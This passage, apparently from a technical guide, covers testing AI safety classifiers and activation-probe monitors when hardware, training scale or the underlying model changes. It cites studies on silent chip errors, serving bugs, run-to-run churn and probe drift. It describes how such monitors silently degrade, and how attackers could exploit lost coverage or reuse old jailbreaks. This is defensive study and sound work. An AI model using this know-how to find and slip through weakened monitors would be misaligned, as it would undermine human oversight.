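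To check for damage from saving or reloading the classifier, the developer scores a fixed set of prompts in the training program, saves the classifier, reloads it in the layout that will serve users and scores the same prompts. The two sets of scores should differ only by rounding. Larger differences may also come from a different tokenizer, a changed prompt template or a conversion to lower precision. For a probe, the saved file has to specify which layer the probe reads and include any constants that rescale the activations. The developer should keep the prompts and scores to check the serving system later.

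### Chips that compute wrongly

All these checks can pass on a machine with a defective chip. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns wrong results without any error signal. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists it among the failures whose source is hardest to locate. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or one per 144,000 GPU-days. At that rate, a guard model that trains on 64 GPUs for two days (128 GPU-days) would have about a 0.1% chance of such an event. The true risk may be higher, because Meta's figure includes only corruption that interrupted training and that engineers traced to its source.

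Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's hardware tests. They trained the same model on each one and on a healthy machine, using deterministic software so any difference had to come from the defect. When they trained from scratch, the faulty machines' loss curves looked identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted apart. One faulty machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, so a 50-step test would have missed its defect.

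They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B to answer multiple-choice questions, a task much closer to training a guard model. Accuracy was about normal on most faulty machines. On one set of questions, training on a faulty machine changed 6.2% of the answers, while using a new random seed on a healthy machine changed 6.7%. The model from the faulty machine was about as good as one from a healthy machine, so a developer who examined only its answers would have no reason to suspect the hardware. Another faulty machine had a sudden jump in loss near the end of training and produced a model with zero accuracy on the same questions, which any test would catch.

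The usual way to screen machines is to run small standard calculations on them. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters, reports that such benchmarks miss more than 60% of defective devices because the errors depend on the data. The paper's tool repeats the exact training work that went wrong, with the same inputs, and has handled 40 incidents at ByteDance. A developer without such a tool can store the results of a short training run on a healthy machine, then repeat the run on each new machine and compare the results. If the loss later jumps, the developer can recompute the suspect steps on another machine of the same type to find out whether the first machine was at fault.

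Automatic protection during training is also becoming practical. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, recompute the latest training step when they detect a harmful update. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors in the forward pass did lasting damage mainly in one part of the attention calculation. Protecting that part and rescaling the gradients slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. Both teams inserted artificial faults, which Ma and colleagues caution may differ from faults in real chips.

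### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

A sound classifier can still give wrong answers if the serving system has a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips.

| Cause | Symptom | Introduced | First fix or rollback |
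|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers for 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | 5 August | 4 September |
| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| New token-selection code exposed a compiler bug | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | 25–26 August | 4 September |

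Anthropic gives several reasons why it missed the bugs even though it ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups of users first. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token didn't necessarily spoil the final answer. Anthropic did not run the evaluations continuously on the production servers, where the routing error occurred. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them with a routine load-balancing change made that day.

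A classifier on the same system could have failed in the same way. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to servers on which the classifier misses every harmful prompt. Overall recall then falls by at most 0.8 percentage points, which could easily go undetected in a test with a few thousand prompts. But Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so an attacker who happened to reach a faulty one could have continued there without effective screening.

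The operator should therefore send the stored prompts to each group of servers separately and compare the results with the stored scores. This test is more sensitive than a chatbot benchmark because a classifier's score for a given prompt should barely change, while a chatbot can answer a question well in many ways.

The test should use the batch sizes and software settings of normal operation. The compiler bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and models, and it could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 hid it until Anthropic removed the workaround in August. The bug was in token selection, so it would probably not have affected a guard model that computes its score directly from the raw scores of "safe" and "unsafe", but it would have affected one that writes out its reasoning first.

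### Comparing repeated runs

If the new system passes all these checks, the developer still needs to find out whether its classifiers differ from the old ones by more than chance. Comparing one old classifier with one new one is not enough, because if their churn is 5%, two runs on the old system might also have differed by 5%. The developer has to train several classifiers on each system, giving every run its own seed, and set every threshold by the same rule.

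The test compares churn between the systems with churn within them. The developer computes the churn of every pair of classifiers, then subtracts the average for pairs from the same system from the average for pairs from different systems. The result is the excess churn. To see how easily chance could produce it, the developer divides the classifiers into two groups in every possible way, regardless of which system they came from, and recalculates the excess each time. The p-value is the share of divisions, including the actual division by system, that give an excess at least as large as the original.

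Suppose each system has three runs, any two classifiers from the same system differ on 3% of inputs, and any two from different systems differ on 5%. The excess churn for the true division is then 2 percentage points. In every other division, each group contains two classifiers from one system and one from the other, so the average difference is 4.33% within groups and 4.11% between them, and the excess is −0.22 points. The true division gives the largest excess of the 10 possible divisions, so the p-value is 1/10, the lowest that three runs per system can produce.

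With k runs on each side, there are half as many divisions as ways to choose k classifiers from 2k, because swapping the names of the two groups doesn't change the excess.

| Runs per system | Classifiers | Possible divisions | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 8 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 10 | 126 | 0.008 |

A developer who wants to use the common limit of 0.05 therefore needs four runs per system. If four old runs are already on file, three new ones are enough, because that split also allows 35 divisions. More test prompts make each churn figure more precise but do not lower the smallest p-value. The 28 pairs among eight classifiers are not independent measurements, because each classifier appears in seven of them.

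Some changes affect excess churn much more than others. For a given input, let a be the probability that a classifier from the old system flags it, and b the probability for the new system. Two old classifiers disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), two new ones with 2b(1 − b), and one of each with a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) − a(1 − a) − b(1 − b) = (a − b)².

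The expected excess churn is the average, over all inputs, of the squared change in an input's chance of being flagged. An input that every old classifier flags and every new one misses adds 1 to the sum, but one whose chance falls from 90% to 80% adds only 0.01. If the chance fell by 10 percentage points for every harmful prompt, recall would also fall by 10 points, but excess churn on those prompts would be only 1 point. The developer should therefore compare average recall as well. A permutation test for a fall in recall is one-sided, so swapping the old and new groups changes the test statistic. With three runs on each side, there are 20 possible arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

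A small p-value shows that the systems produce different classifiers, but not that the new ones are worse. The difference could come from a fault or a harmless change in settings, and the developer has to return to the earlier checks to find out which. A fault can also be present when the p-value is large, because the test can miss moderate differences with only four runs on each side. In the study by Ma and colleagues, faulty machines changed no more answers than a new seed did.

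### When only one run is affordable

A developer who can do only one full training run on the new system can still do all the equivalence checks, since none of them needs a second. They can also compare the new classifier with old runs on file. With n old runs, any of the n + 1 classifiers could be labelled the new one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). Reaching 0.05 takes 19 old runs, which few developers will have. With three or four, the comparison is only a rough guide. If the old classifiers differ from one another on 2–4% of inputs and the new one differs from all of them on 9%, it is worth checking the training system again and, if possible, doing a second run with another seed.

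Another option is to train a much smaller classifier five times on each system, using the same code and the same kinds of parallelism. This makes the full permutation test practical, although it can miss faults that depend on model size or training length.

A single training run cannot show whether a two-point change in recall came from the new system or from chance, or how much the new system's classifiers vary from run to run. Tests of the final candidate can still establish that it is good enough to release, but the next classifier from the same system could be worse, so it needs the same tests.

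## What changes when a classifier is retrained at larger scale

A developer who retrains a classifier at larger scale expects its decisions to change, and has to find out which ones did, and why.

"Larger scale" can mean more training data, a model with more parameters, or a larger batch spread over more devices. Developers often change all three together, because more data and a bigger model both lengthen training and extra devices shorten it again. To tell the effects apart, a developer can make the changes one at a time on the new system:

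| Training data | Model | Batch | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 512 | – |
| new | old | 512 | effect of more data |
| new | larger | 512 | effect of a larger model |
| new | larger | 2,048 | effect of a larger batch |

Each row needs several runs with different seeds, since run-to-run variation could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of scale. The order of the rows can also matter. If a large model learns more from the extra data than a small one does, that gain appears in the table as an effect of model size. Testing every combination would take eight rows, which few developers can afford at full size.

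### More training data

New data almost always differs in kind from the old data, so it can move the operating point as well as improve the classifier. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) come close to isolating the effect of adding data in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They trained a small classifier on 75,022 prompts and again on 97,354, with the same settings, the same test set and labels from the same larger guard model. Recall rose from 48.7% to 50.0%, but the false-positive rate also rose from 16.7% to 19.3%, or about 16 more false alarms on the 600 harmless prompts in the test set. The classifier may simply have become more likely to flag any prompt. The clearest gain was in self-harm, a category with few training examples, where F1 rose by 0.071. The added prompts came from four datasets whose licences restrict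 commercial use, so the mix of data changed along with the amount.

The mix matters because a classifier learns how common harmful inputs are as well as what they look like. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models from Alibaba in three sizes. It reports that doubling the share of harmless examples, from an even split, made a model more permissive on borderline inputs. (A later passage gives the opposite direction for two models used in labelling, apparently by mistake.) Probability theory predicts the size of this effect for an ideal classifier. If such a classifier gives an input a score of p after training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, doubling the harmless ones halves the odds of harm, and the new score is

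p′ = p / (p + 2(1 − p)).

A score of 0.60 becomes 0.43. With the threshold at 0.50, every input that used to score between 0.50 and 0.67 now passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 restores the old decisions. Real classifiers follow the formula only roughly, but it explains how a larger dataset can lower recall without making the classifier worse at ranking inputs.

Other experiments confirm that false positives are especially sensitive to the composition of the training data. *TWGuard* (2026) adapted a guard model to a local language setting and trained variants on different proportions of harmful examples. The variants had similar F1 scores, but the best one's false-positive rate was about a fifth of one alternative's and a ninth of another's. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, kept the base model, seed and number of examples fixed and changed only how the examples were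 built, so that each one pointed to the first harmful turn in a conversation instead of covering the whole exchange. This reduced the false-positive rate from 45.90% to 27.05%. A change in labelling practice can therefore have a larger effect than a 30% increase in data.

Some classifiers barely benefit from more data. *ForeSight* (2026) compares harm detectors retrained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the same pool. Latent Guard's F1 score rose steadily from 62.81 to 68.82, while MULI's dipped from 43.71 to 43.00 before reaching 45.89. RoBERTa, a small text classifier, scored 49.84 every time, which suggests that it made the same decisions regardless of the amount of data, perhaps by giving every input the same answer. A developer who sees a result like this should check the individual decisions before concluding that the classifier has reached its limit.

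### A larger batch on more devices

Suppose the old classifier was trained on 64 devices with 8 examples each, which gives a batch of 512. The new system has 256 devices, also with 8 examples each, so its batch is 2,048. If the training set has 102,400 examples, one pass through it used to give 200 weight updates and now gives 50. With the same learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights), the new classifier may end up much less fully trained than the old one. Its scores may then be less extreme, and both recall and the false-positive rate can change at a fixed threshold.

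The safest remedy is to give each device 2 examples instead of 8, which restores the batch of 512 and the 200 updates. But devices run less efficiently with so few examples each, so developers often keep the larger batch and raise the learning rate.

The linear scaling rule raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Let η be the old learning rate and g₁ to g₄ the gradients of four consecutive batches of 512. Four ordinary updates move the weights by η(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄). One update on all 2,048 examples uses the average gradient and a new learning rate η′, so it moves the weights by η′(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)/4. The two movements are equal if η′ = 4η. This argument assumes that the gradient barely changes over four updates, which is least plausible early in training and with very large batches.

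The square-root rule would only double the learning rate. It suits Adam and similar optimisers, which divide each gradient by its recent typical size. When chance differences between examples dominate the gradient, averaging over four times as many examples halves that typical size. This doubles the optimiser's step in the useful direction, and doubling the learning rate makes that step four times as long.

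*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a result that falls between the two rules. The best learning rate for a small language model grew as the batch size to the power 0.558, so a batch four times as large needed a learning rate about 2.2 times as high. When each batch size used its best learning rate, the final loss varied by no more than 0.004 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. A larger batch therefore need not do any harm, but the developer has to search for the right learning rate instead of relying on either rule.

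Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, even the best learning rate can't prevent a loss of quality. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an estimate from earlier work, in which the critical batch in tokens depends mainly on the total number of training tokens D:

B* = 22.91 × D^0.47.

For a billion training tokens, the formula gives about 390,000 tokens per batch. A guard model may train on far fewer tokens, such as 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each. For those 50 million tokens, the formula gives about 95,000 tokens per batch, or 190 examples. By that estimate, the new batch of 2,048 examples and the old batch of 512 would both be much too large. The estimate is only a warning sign, however, because the formula comes from training language models from scratch on at least a billion tokens.

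*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size is near zero at the start of training, rises quickly and then levels off. The pattern was much the same in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. When the batch size was increased during training, a 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly lower loss than in the original run and needed 43% fewer updates. Most guard models start from a trained language model, so they may tolerate a larger batch from the beginning, but none of these experiments tested that.

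Published guard-model recipes can use much smaller batches than a large cluster would. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes guard models trained for 4,000 updates on batches of 16, or 64,000 examples in all. Batches of 2,048 would be 128 times as large, so the same examples would give 31 updates. The linear and square-root rules for scaling the learning rate with batch size would then recommend rates that differ by a factor of 11.

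To isolate the effect of batch size, the developer should train the classifier twice on the same 256 devices, once with 2 examples per device and once with 8. Comparing with the old 64-device system would add the effects of different parallelism. Matching losses would not rule out an effect, because recall at a very low false-positive rate could still differ.

### Larger models

A larger guard model usually scores better than a smaller one from the same family. The best independent evidence is *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 guard models in English and Chinese on prompts, the reasoning that a language model wrote in response, and its final answer. The table gives F1 scores for the smallest and largest version tested in each of five families.

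| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Reasoning, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 → 8 | 47.1 → 73.1 | 53.0 → 73.3 | 52.9 → 63.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 → 9 | 49.0 → 59.4 | 50.6 → 64.5 | 53.9 → 59.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 → 8 | 84.2 → 87.3 | 89.7 → 92.3 | 71.8 → 75.7 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 → 8 | 82.7 → 90.6 | 86.6 → 93.2 | 65.9 → 82.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 → 8 | 87.7 → 87.5 | 90.2 → 91.0 | 76.6 → 84.3 |

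YuFeng-XGuard shows how much the benefit of scale can depend on the task. A model 13 times as large was no better on English prompts but scored almost 8 points higher on reasoning. A developer who tested only one of these tasks could have missed the improvement or assumed that it applied to everything.

Wu and colleagues also compare Qwen3Guard-8B with YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which has the same base model but was trained on 2.80 million examples instead of 1.19 million. YuFeng-XGuard was better on reasoning and final answers, but not on prompts. They call this evidence suggestive because the two developers also used different labels and training methods. *GuardReasoner* reports gains from both larger models and more data, but its developers ran those tests themselves.

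Language can matter more than model size. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores on RTP-LX, a set of multilingual prompts, for its models in strict mode, which counts controversial material as unsafe. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the score by 1.9 points in English and 12.7 in Arabic. On multilingual answers, however, the 8-billion model averaged 77.6, slightly below the 4-billion model's 78.1. For politically sensitive content in Chinese, a harm category the report scores separately, most of the gain came between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters (84.3 to 88.1 on prompts), and the largest model added only half a point.

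The choice of threshold can reverse the effect of size. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports results for the same three Qwen3Guard models in two modes on another multilingual test. In loose mode, which lets controversial material pass, average F1 rose with model size, from 82.6 to 86.8 to 87.1. In strict mode, it fell from 79.9 to 79.6 to 78.9. The averages in Qwen's own report use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but an operator who has to choose one mode for all traffic can't do that.

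In an evaluation with the opposite result, Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that smaller models did better in both families he compared:

| Guard model | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 59.9% | 57.6% | 35.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 48.4% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
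| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 62.4% | 44.9% | 5.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 54.7% | 32.2% | 4.1% |

Young concludes that safety classification may not benefit from size as other language tasks do, but his figures for Llama Guard 3 don't support this. The smaller model catches more harmful prompts, but it also blocks more than a third of harmless ones, and its accuracy is higher because nearly two-thirds of the test prompts are harmful. The larger model might have caught just as many harmful prompts with a lower threshold. The ShieldGemma result is harder to dismiss, because the two models' false-positive rates are close and the larger model's recall is 12.7 points lower. But Wu and colleagues found the larger ShieldGemma better. They also describe both versions as blocking far too much harmless content, whereas in Young's test both let about 95% of it through. Differences in test prompts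 and set-up evidently affected these results at least as much as model size did.

*ShieldGemma* offers a cleaner comparison, because Google used the same 10,500 examples, batch size and learning rate for models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. The 27-billion-parameter model scored below the 9-billion one on three of four test sets, including OpenAI's moderation data (0.886 against 0.907). The training recipe could be the cause, since a learning rate that suits one size may not suit another. In Qwen's tests, the larger model scored about the same as the smaller one on English prompts (70.0 against 70.4) but 6 points higher on the multilingual RTP-LX. ShieldGemma's synthetic training data was only in English, so the gain in other languages probably came from the larger base model.

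Upgrading to a newer generation of a classifier can reduce performance mostly in one language. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and a different base model from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. In tests by Wu and colleagues, its F1 score was 4 points lower than its predecessor's on English prompts and 16 points lower on Chinese prompts. Qwen's tests also show a decline, including one of 12 points on multilingual answers. Comparisons across model families isolate the effect of size even less. *GLiGuard* (2026) points out that ShieldGemma-27B, the largest model it compares, does worse than several smaller ones, and concludes that data and training strategy matter more than size. But the paper introduces its own small model, and the models it compares differ in much more than size.

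Calibration can change as well. In a well-calibrated classifier, for example, 80% of the inputs that score 0.80 are harmful. Expected calibration error is the average gap between scores and actual frequencies. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured it on answers from ten language models. The average error fell from 31.7% for the first Llama Guard to 24.8% for Llama Guard 2, but the error rose slightly on answers from three of the models. A threshold that worked for the old version may therefore have a different effect in the new one, and the effect may depend on which model wrote the answer.

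### Size and resistance to attack

Higher accuracy on ordinary inputs does not imply greater resistance to attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models of 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters as classifiers for six tasks, including spam detection and judging which of two answers is less harmful. They then measured how often an attack turned a correct decision into a wrong one.

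Larger models were often, but not always, harder to attack. On some tasks size made no clear difference, and on spam a model about 50 times as large as another was easier to attack. The spam classifiers were all at least 98% accurate on ordinary messages, so a standard test would have done little to reveal this weakness.

Size helped more when Howe and colleagues added successful attacks to the training data. Larger models then learned more from each example and often resisted new types of attack better, although they needed more computation to reach the same resistance. A developer who wants a larger classifier to be more robust should therefore include attacks in its training and not rely on size alone. When comparing versions, the developer also has to allow the attacker the same amount of computation against each, because the researchers found that attack success rises steadily with the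 computation spent.

### Equal scores on the test, different behaviour elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently on inputs that the data doesn't represent.

Suppose two classifiers each catch 950 of 1,000 harmful test prompts, all of which are direct requests. One has learned to recognise requests for malware in any form, while the other relies partly on the wording of a direct request. On 100 prompts that ask for the same malware as part of a story, the first catches 90 and the second 20. Testing both on another 10,000 direct requests would measure their recall on such requests more precisely but would not reveal this difference. Measuring churn would not reveal it either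 if the two classifiers agreed on every direct request.

More training data helps if it includes correctly labelled stories, because training then penalises the second classifier. Adding more direct requests would not help. A larger model doesn't solve the problem either, because it can learn both rules as easily as a small model can, and nothing in the data favours the better one.

Young's evaluation shows that models' accuracy can differ widely on prompts from outside public datasets. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy fell from 66.2% on public prompts to 27.6% on 145 new ones, nearly all harmful and many presented as business or research questions. Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%, and the small Llama Guard 3 from 60.9% to 51.0%. Llama Guard 3 had the lowest score of the three on the public prompts and by far the highest on the new ones, though it also flags many harmless inputs, which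 must have helped. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

These models come from different developers, so the comparison does not strictly demonstrate underspecification, which concerns models trained with the same recipe. Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training but says he can't prove it. He also wrote the new prompts to be difficult, so lower scores on them are unsurprising. The change in ranking is more informative for a developer, because it means that a public benchmark could lead them to choose the wrong version.

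### Whether a better score justifies less testing

Suppose a larger classifier catches 94% of harmful test prompts, compared with 90% for the old one, at the same false-positive rate. Its developer might argue that since the old version was good enough to release and the new one is better, most of the earlier tests don't need to be repeated.

The argument holds for average performance on inputs like those in the test. If the test set is large, represents current traffic and played no part in training, a clear gain is good evidence that the new version will catch more harmful prompts of the same kinds. A large gain also takes fewer prompts to confirm than a small one. A gain is plausible even before testing, because when Wu and colleagues combined the results for the two languages, the largest model in each of the five families beat the smallest on prompts, reasoning and final answers.

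Churn can be high even when recall rises, so a retrained classifier can miss individual prompts that the old one caught. For example, if the new classifier misses 6% of harmful prompts, the old one might have caught all of them. If those prompts include a jailbreak that the developer had already fixed, an attacker who kept a copy can use it again.

The argument also fails for slices that contribute little to the average, such as the Chinese prompts on which Llama Guard 4 lost 16 points. It fails for attacks too, because attackers keep trying prompts until one works and then repeat it, rather than sampling at random from the developer's test set. A classifier with 94% recall and an easily found weakness can be less secure than one with 90% recall whose misses follow no pattern.

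Checking for lost prompts takes little work. The developer scores the stored harmful prompts with both versions and lists those that only the old one catches. If the list is short and scattered across categories, the better average score is more reassuring. If most of the lost prompts share a language, a topic or a method of attack, the developer has found a weakness that the average did not show and knows where to test further.

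## Replacing the model whose activations a classifier reads

An activation probe can stop working when the model it reads is retrained, even if the probe itself hasn't changed. Its developer fitted its weights and threshold to the original model's activations, and the retrained model computes different activations for the same prompt. No error message appears, because the probe still returns a score for every prompt.

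Three studies from 2026 measured how badly such probes fail, with results ranging from complete failure to a threshold that needs resetting. Much of the difference may come from how the studies were set up.

### How a new backbone moves the scores

A linear probe computes

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b, where z_j = (h_j − m_j) / v_j.

Here h_j is activation number j for the prompt, and m_j and v_j are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the prompts used to fit the probe. The weights w_j and the constant b come from training, and T is the threshold. When the developer replaces the backbone, h_j changes, but w_j, b, m_j, v_j and T are still the values set for the old backbone.

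If the new backbone raises each activation j by the same amount c_j for every prompt, every score moves by the sum of w_j c_j / v_j over all j. As in the earlier example that added 0.10 to every score, AUROC stays the same but the false-positive rate can change. The new backbone can also spread the scores more widely, which pushes more of them past the threshold even if their mean doesn't change.

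If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate at threshold T is 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ), where Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution below a. The table applies this formula to invented numbers, with T = 0.65 throughout.

| Harmless scores under the new backbone | Mean | Standard deviation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
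| Unchanged | −4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0% |
| Higher mean | −3.0 | 2.0 | 3.4% |
| Wider spread | −4.0 | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| Higher mean and wider spread | −3.0 | 2.5 | 7.2% |
| Lower mean | −5.0 | 2.0 | 0.2% |

If the scores of harmful prompts also fell by one point, the probe in the last row now misses more of them, even though the row looks like an improvement.

The same shift increases the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter, so it matters most to developers who run probes at very low false-positive rates. Raising the mean score by half a standard deviation multiplies a false-positive rate of 5% by 2.5, a rate of 1% by 3.4 and a rate of 0.1% by 4.8.

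### Simulated drift and the claim of one degree

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated changes to a model instead of retraining it. They ran 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, through two Qwen language models. For each comment, they kept the last token's activations, a list of about a thousand numbers, and scaled the list to length 1. They trained a linear classifier on these lists, then added artificial drift to the test data.

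At a drift setting of 0.028, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its wrong verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that developers must retrain such classifiers with every model update.

They describe a drift of 0.02 as turning the activations by about 1 degree. The formulas in their appendix show that this is true of their directional drift, which adds one fixed vector with a total length of 0.02, but not of their Gaussian drift. The Gaussian drift adds an independent random number, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to each of the 896 activations, so the added noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the original activations, so it turns them by arctan(0.60), or about 31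 degrees. At 0.028, the angle is about 40 degrees.

In the Gaussian drift experiment, a linear classifier failed after a large random disturbance. The results also suggest that it tolerates some drift, since settings below 0.01 reduced AUROC by less than 5%, and 0.01 already corresponds to about 17 degrees.

The reported collapse under directional drift is hard to explain. Adding the same vector to every input shifts all linear scores by the same amount, and rescaling to length 1 afterwards makes little difference, so AUROC should hardly change. Either the experiment didn't follow the published formula, or something else caused the collapse. The researchers caution that their drift may not resemble real updates and say the size of drift in production is unknown.

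A linear classifier's confidence is high whenever its score is far from zero. Random drift can move a score to the wrong side of zero and leave it just as far away, so the classifier is wrong but still highly confident. High average confidence therefore doesn't show that the classifier still works.

### Fine-tuned and quantized backbones

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested linear probes on two real backbones, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes covered four tasks: detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal data, and telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. Duan quantized or fine-tuned the backbones in up to twelve ways and applied the original probes to the changed versions at six layers. With five probes per combination, this gave 2,520 tests.

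Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The developer can keep these separate or merge them into the backbone. QLoRA trains the additional weights on a quantized backbone.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all types | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
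| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the new weights, not from how the operator serves them. The damage varied widely with the classifier's task. Across all updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of tests for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the backbone to remove personal data from text, which may have disturbed the information that the personal-data probe used.

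The percentages are less precise than one would expect from 2,520 tests, because the 1,680 fine-tuning tests come from only eight sets of LoRA or QLoRA weights, each tested with many probes. Duan's confidence intervals for LoRA, about 4 percentage points either way, are too narrow because they are calculated as if all the tests were independent. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is still convincing because it is very large and appears in both backbones.

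Duan did not report how many harmless prompts crossed a threshold chosen before the update. The reassuring result for quantization is therefore mainly about how the classifier ranks prompts, and quantizing the backbone could still move scores across the threshold.

### Public model releases

Shire and Kim took pairs of public models, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and fitted a linear probe to the older model in each pair. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the newer model. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, which makes 18 tests, and the table shows six of these.

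| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base → instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base → instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
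| Tulu 3 8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average over 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts, so it differs from 15.12/1.01.) AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one, the update to Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2.

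That last update is the most dangerous because the probe now misses almost two-thirds of harmful prompts, up from about a quarter. Users would complain if a classifier suddenly blocked 15% of harmless requests, but nobody would complain if it became too permissive. In a cascade, the rise to 15% would send about fifteen times as many harmless prompts to the guard model.

Harmless prompts that sound dangerous were also wrongly flagged much more often. When Shire and Kim ran 250 of them through the first Mistral update, the share flagged at one of the middle layers rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

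The evidence is less clear on which updates are riskiest. In one group of nine tests, which mostly compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In a second group of nine, which mostly compared successive versions or training stages of instruction-tuned models, it at least doubled in only two. But the researchers gave every model in the first group plain text, without the chat formatting that instruction-tuned models are trained to use, so the missing formatting could explain part of the difference. Changing the GPU could not explain the difference, because it moved the false-positive rate by at most 0.3% in the hardware check described earlier.

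A short fine-tuning run can raise a classifier's false-positive rate as much as a long one. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data for 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer reached 21 times its target. The same number of steps on general instructions gave 1.6 times the target. Longer runs did not produce higher rates with either kind of data, though each result comes from a single training run.

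### Why AUROC fell in one study and held in the other

Duan and Shire and Kim both used linear probes on real backbones, yet AUROC often fell by 0.05 or more after fine-tuning in one study and never did in the other's 18 tests. The kind of update can't be the whole explanation. Shire and Kim also tested LoRA, and their median loss of AUROC was about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. Several other differences could have contributed:

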